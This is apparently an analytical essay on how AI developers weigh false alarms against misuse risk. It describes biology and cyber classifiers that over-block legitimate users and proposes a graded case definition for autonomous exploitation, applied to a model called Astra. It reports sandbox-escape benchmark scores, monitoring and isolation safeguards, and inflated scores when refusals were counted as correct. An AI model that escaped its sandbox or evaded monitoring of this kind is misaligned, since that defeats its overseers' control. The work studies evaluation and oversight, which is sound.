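Developers have published little about how they weigh false alarms against the risk of misuse. The clearest account is Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system passed it to a less capable model. The paper says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted the false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

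In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results, and students learning biology, should notice the difference most. Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained no use for professional drug development.

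If the burden of screening in the invented example also fell by 85%, from 2 units to 0.3, the threshold for using it would fall from 2.5% to about 0.4%. A developer that improves its filters can therefore justify acting on weaker suspicions. The real reduction was probably smaller than 85%, because the blocks hurt professional biologists most, and the update did little for them. Research on dangerous substances can also produce useful medicines, such as the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from work on snake venom.

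The 85% also measures only how often the filter acts, and a filter that flagged nothing would reduce false alarms by 100%. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests, but it did not publish how many it misses.

Cyber safeguards have similar drawbacks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review a paused action and continue, but for customers who reach the model through their own software, the task would stop. When a developer judges a harmless model dangerous, *C* is the combined harm from these interruptions and from defenders fixing flaws later than they could have.

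### Proposals for acting earlier

Developers already spend much of their time in the middle zone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early-warning alert, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Three proposals from 2026 address what should happen in such cases.

#### Warning levels

A proposal from June 2026 would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels below them. Its rationale is that these thresholds describe the full path to harm, from an idea to a working weapon, which nobody can ethically test. A developer needs good evidence on every step to declare a threshold crossed, but can declare it not crossed by pointing to one step that is missing or uncertain. Honest evaluators will therefore tend to conclude that a threshold has not been crossed.

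For example, if harm requires five steps and evaluators are 90% sure that a model can help with each one, they can be only 59% sure that it can help with all five, assuming the judgements are independent. A developer that waits until it is 90% sure will report that the threshold has not been crossed, although 59% is far above the confidence needed to justify any low-burden safeguard.

The tendency is sometimes justified. If a weapon needs five steps and a model can't help with one of them, that gap may protect everyone. But an attacker might complete the step another way, by recruiting a specialist or buying a service, so a single gap is less reassuring than it appears.

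Under the proposal, warnings would depend on things a laboratory can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how often somebody has to correct the model. Each warning would trigger safeguards chosen beforehand, and a developer that wanted to skip them would have to explain why. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this. The main risk is that warnings become routine, so the safeguards have to be easy enough to use often.

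#### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers for treating thresholds as yes-or-no points and for relying on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". It identifies a few examples that are more precise. Magic, an AI company, refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI suggested in its 2023 framework that doubling an attacker's productivity might count as high risk, but dropped the figure from a later version.

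Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as how independently a model can work and how many targets an attacker can reach. Each link carries probabilities, so new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the others. The network could supply the *p* required for the treatment threshold. It can also show that two test results share a cause, which stops an evaluator from counting the same evidence twice.

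The numbers for such a network are hard to find. Where data is scarce, Jackson and colleagues would ask experts for estimates, but the specialists and forecasters who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial were far off. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has an objective set of cases against which to validate the network, and that society, not statisticians, should decide how much risk is intolerable. A network would make the reasoning easier to inspect, but it could also make guesses look more precise than they are.

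#### Preset triggers

Raj Panjabi prefers a much simpler trigger. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and waited. The trigger helped them avoid an overreaction, and would have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

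Panjabi is watching for three signs in AI:

- a person without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert
- somebody orders a dangerous DNA sequence that an AI system designed
- AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires

He pairs them with independent testing of models, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening by DNA suppliers. Testing and tracing mostly help people notice that a trigger has occurred, but they don't determine what to do next. The bird flu trigger also worked because hospitals had years of normal data for comparison, and there is no such baseline yet for AI misuse.

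### A draft definition

Cybersecurity is the best place to try a full case definition, because testers can check whether an attack works. The draft below is an invented example that no developer or regulator uses. It covers one ability, finding and exploiting software flaws autonomously, which is roughly the first of the two conditions for OpenAI's Critical threshold.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
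| Condition | Given only a goal, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks. |
| Test conditions | Testers use a version that doesn't refuse, with tools and budget fixed beforehand. |
| Entry criterion | The model produces working attacks for at least half of the flaws in a public exploit benchmark. This is necessary but earns no credit. |
| Main sign | Starting from unknown flaws, the model produces a working attack on the current official release of a hardened system. Each system counts once. |
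| Supporting signs | (a) It finds and exploits an unknown flaw in other widely used software. (b) It produces working attacks for at least half of a set of serious flaws that became public after its training. (c) It averages at least 50% on long simulated attacks. |
| Overlap | Supporting signs that come from the same program count once. |
| Exclusions | A main or supporting sign doesn't count if the model could have memorised the answer, the target lacked a standard protection, or a person supplied ideas. A failure doesn't count if refusals, a faulty set-up or weak elicitation could explain it. |

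The verdict then determines the safeguards. Each of the three upper grades adds to the safeguards of the one below.

| Verdict | Evidence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Not a case | The model fails the entry criterion, or full testing finds no signs | Ordinary safeguards |
| Undetermined | Too little valid evidence | Keep the previous model's safeguards and retest within 30 days |
| Suspected | Entry criterion and one supporting sign, or the developer says it cannot rule the ability out | Isolated testing, encrypted weights, monitoring of all tool use, no outside access except for testers |
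| Probable | Entry criterion and either one main sign or three supporting signs | No general release until the safeguards pass outside testing; advanced cyber functions for vetted defenders only |
| Confirmed | Entry criterion and main signs on three systems of at least two kinds, one of them demonstrated by an outside team | Outside review before the developer relaxes any safeguard |

Several of these choices come directly from medicine. Like the ANA test for lupus, the entry criterion mainly has to avoid missing cases, so a contaminated benchmark is acceptable because contamination mostly raises scores. The "suspected" grade requires little evidence because its safeguards are relatively cheap and the model is usually still unreleased. A developer's warning is enough for that grade because companies have more reason to play down a danger that delays their product than to exaggerate it, although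 some might welcome the publicity.

The 50% figure is arbitrary, but OpenAI already publishes thresholds of this kind for biology, which suggests that it could do so for cybersecurity too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists an indicative threshold for each of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Most are set at the level of an expert who outperforms 80% of other experts. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology as a precaution.

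One of those tests also shows why the draft needs a rule about refusals. Astra scored 63% on it, below the mark of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when the company counted the questions Astra refused to answer as correct.

### Astra under the draft

On 7 August 2026, there was little public evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) referred to strong results from the previous few days and to expert assessments, but gave no scores. Results were available to judge by 1 September, and the system card added more two days later.

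| | 7 August | 1 September | 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry criterion | No score published | Met | Met |
| Main signs | None published | Two (browser, operating system) | The same two |
| Supporting signs | None published | One (unknown flaws in V8) | Two (V8, simulated attacks) |
| Verdict | Suspected | Probable | Probable |

Astra counts as suspected in August only because OpenAI said it could not rule the ability out. An outsider could not have classified it that way from data. The safeguards OpenAI announced that day closely match the draft's, and included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of every tool-using version. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

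By 1 September, Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system met the criteria for a probable case. The system card then reported that OpenAI's experts had supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser, and the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. The draft definition would exclude that success. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours, and the draft would count that second success.

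Astra still falls short of "confirmed" for two reasons. The draft requires successes against three hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two. The draft also requires an outside team to demonstrate one of the successes. When Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. It used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because a difference in elicitation could explain it. In OpenAI's test, Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet access.

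OpenAI classified the model as Critical, but under the draft definition it is only a probable case. The draft may reasonably seem too strict, because a model that can break into a current browser without help is already dangerous, and requiring a third system repeats the problem of thresholds that favour "not crossed". The strictness matters less than it would under a yes-or-no rule, because a probable case already triggers most of the safeguards, including limits on advanced functions like those OpenAI imposed.

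### Would one benchmark have done as well?

A rule based on a single benchmark would be much quicker to apply. If OpenAI had used ExploitBench with a cut-off of 50%, Astra's perfect score would have produced the same verdict as weeks of expert work. But other cyber tests would have led to a different verdict. The scores in the table come from the system card, except for the ExploitGym score, which comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

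| Test | What it measures | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra at a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attacks on known flaws | 100% | – | Crossed |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Analysing software without its source code | 99% | 69% | Crossed |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | Long simulated attacks | 59% | 27% | Crossed |
| Sandbox Bench | Escaping from restricted software | 45% | 5% | Not crossed |
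| ExploitGym | Attacks on known flaws | 42% | – | Not crossed |
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real software and hardware | 38% | 15% | Not crossed |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure almost the same skill, yet Astra's scores on them are 58 points apart. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. ExploitBench combines the best results of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress. ExploitGym gives no partial credit and requires the model to use the flaw the testers intended. Contamination may also have raised Astra's ExploitBench score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public.

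A separate cut-off for each benchmark would solve part of this. If the cut-off on FrontierCyber were 30%, for example, Astra would meet it and Sol would not. But someone would have to choose that number without knowing the scores and without a group of known cases as a guide. ExploitBench is also saturated, since Astra reached the top score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

The draft does better mainly because it relies on direct demonstrations, and less because it combines several signs. A simpler rule, "two working attacks on hardened systems", would have given almost the same result on 1 September. The draft's other parts add a verdict in August, before those demonstrations existed, and a written reason for ignoring the attack on the incomplete browser.

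### Three objections

The draft's author already knew Astra's results, so the draft's fit to Astra is not evidence in its favour. For instance, the draft allows a developer's warning to establish a suspected case, which suits a date when OpenAI had published a warning but no scores. The author could have adjusted the cut-offs just as easily. If "confirmed" required two systems and no outside team, Astra would have been confirmed by 3 September. A fair trial would register the wording and testing details, then apply the definition to a model that nobody has tested yet.

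Correctly flagging Astra would prove very little about the rule's sensitivity. Even a rule that detects only 5% of dangerous models would have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging it, so one success can't rule out a sensitivity that low. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 80%, the rule would have to flag 14 dangerous models in a row, and nobody has 14 confirmed cases.

Testing the draft on one model also can't show whether it raises false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful second case because OpenAI rated it High, not Critical. Sol broke into one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, 21 of which involve unknown flaws. If Sol also meets the entry criterion, the draft would probably class it as suspected. That would be either a false alarm or an early warning, depending on what Sol could have done with as much time and help as Astra had. OpenAI could find out by giving Sol the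 same browser and operating system as Astra.

Conditional dependence is harder to fix. All the flaws in ExploitBench and in OpenAI's newer version of it are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. V8 also supplies 181 of ExploitGym's 869 challenges and some of those in a fourth test, SEC-bench Pro. A model that was unusually good at V8 tasks could score well on all four tests and be much weaker on other software.

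The draft's overlap rule therefore counts V8 results once. It may still be too generous, because OpenAI has not named the browser that Astra attacked. If it was Chrome, one of the main signs could depend on the same knowledge as the V8 results.

The overlap rule also doesn't correct for general ability, which can raise a model's scores on tests of completely different programs. Main signs are less vulnerable to this, because a working attack on a hardened system is an instance of the danger and not just a clue to it. Testers must still infer from success on two or three systems that the model could attack "many", and that inference is weaker if the systems have similar kinds of flaw. Testers could choose targets written in different programming languages and by different companies, so that the successes are as independent as possible.
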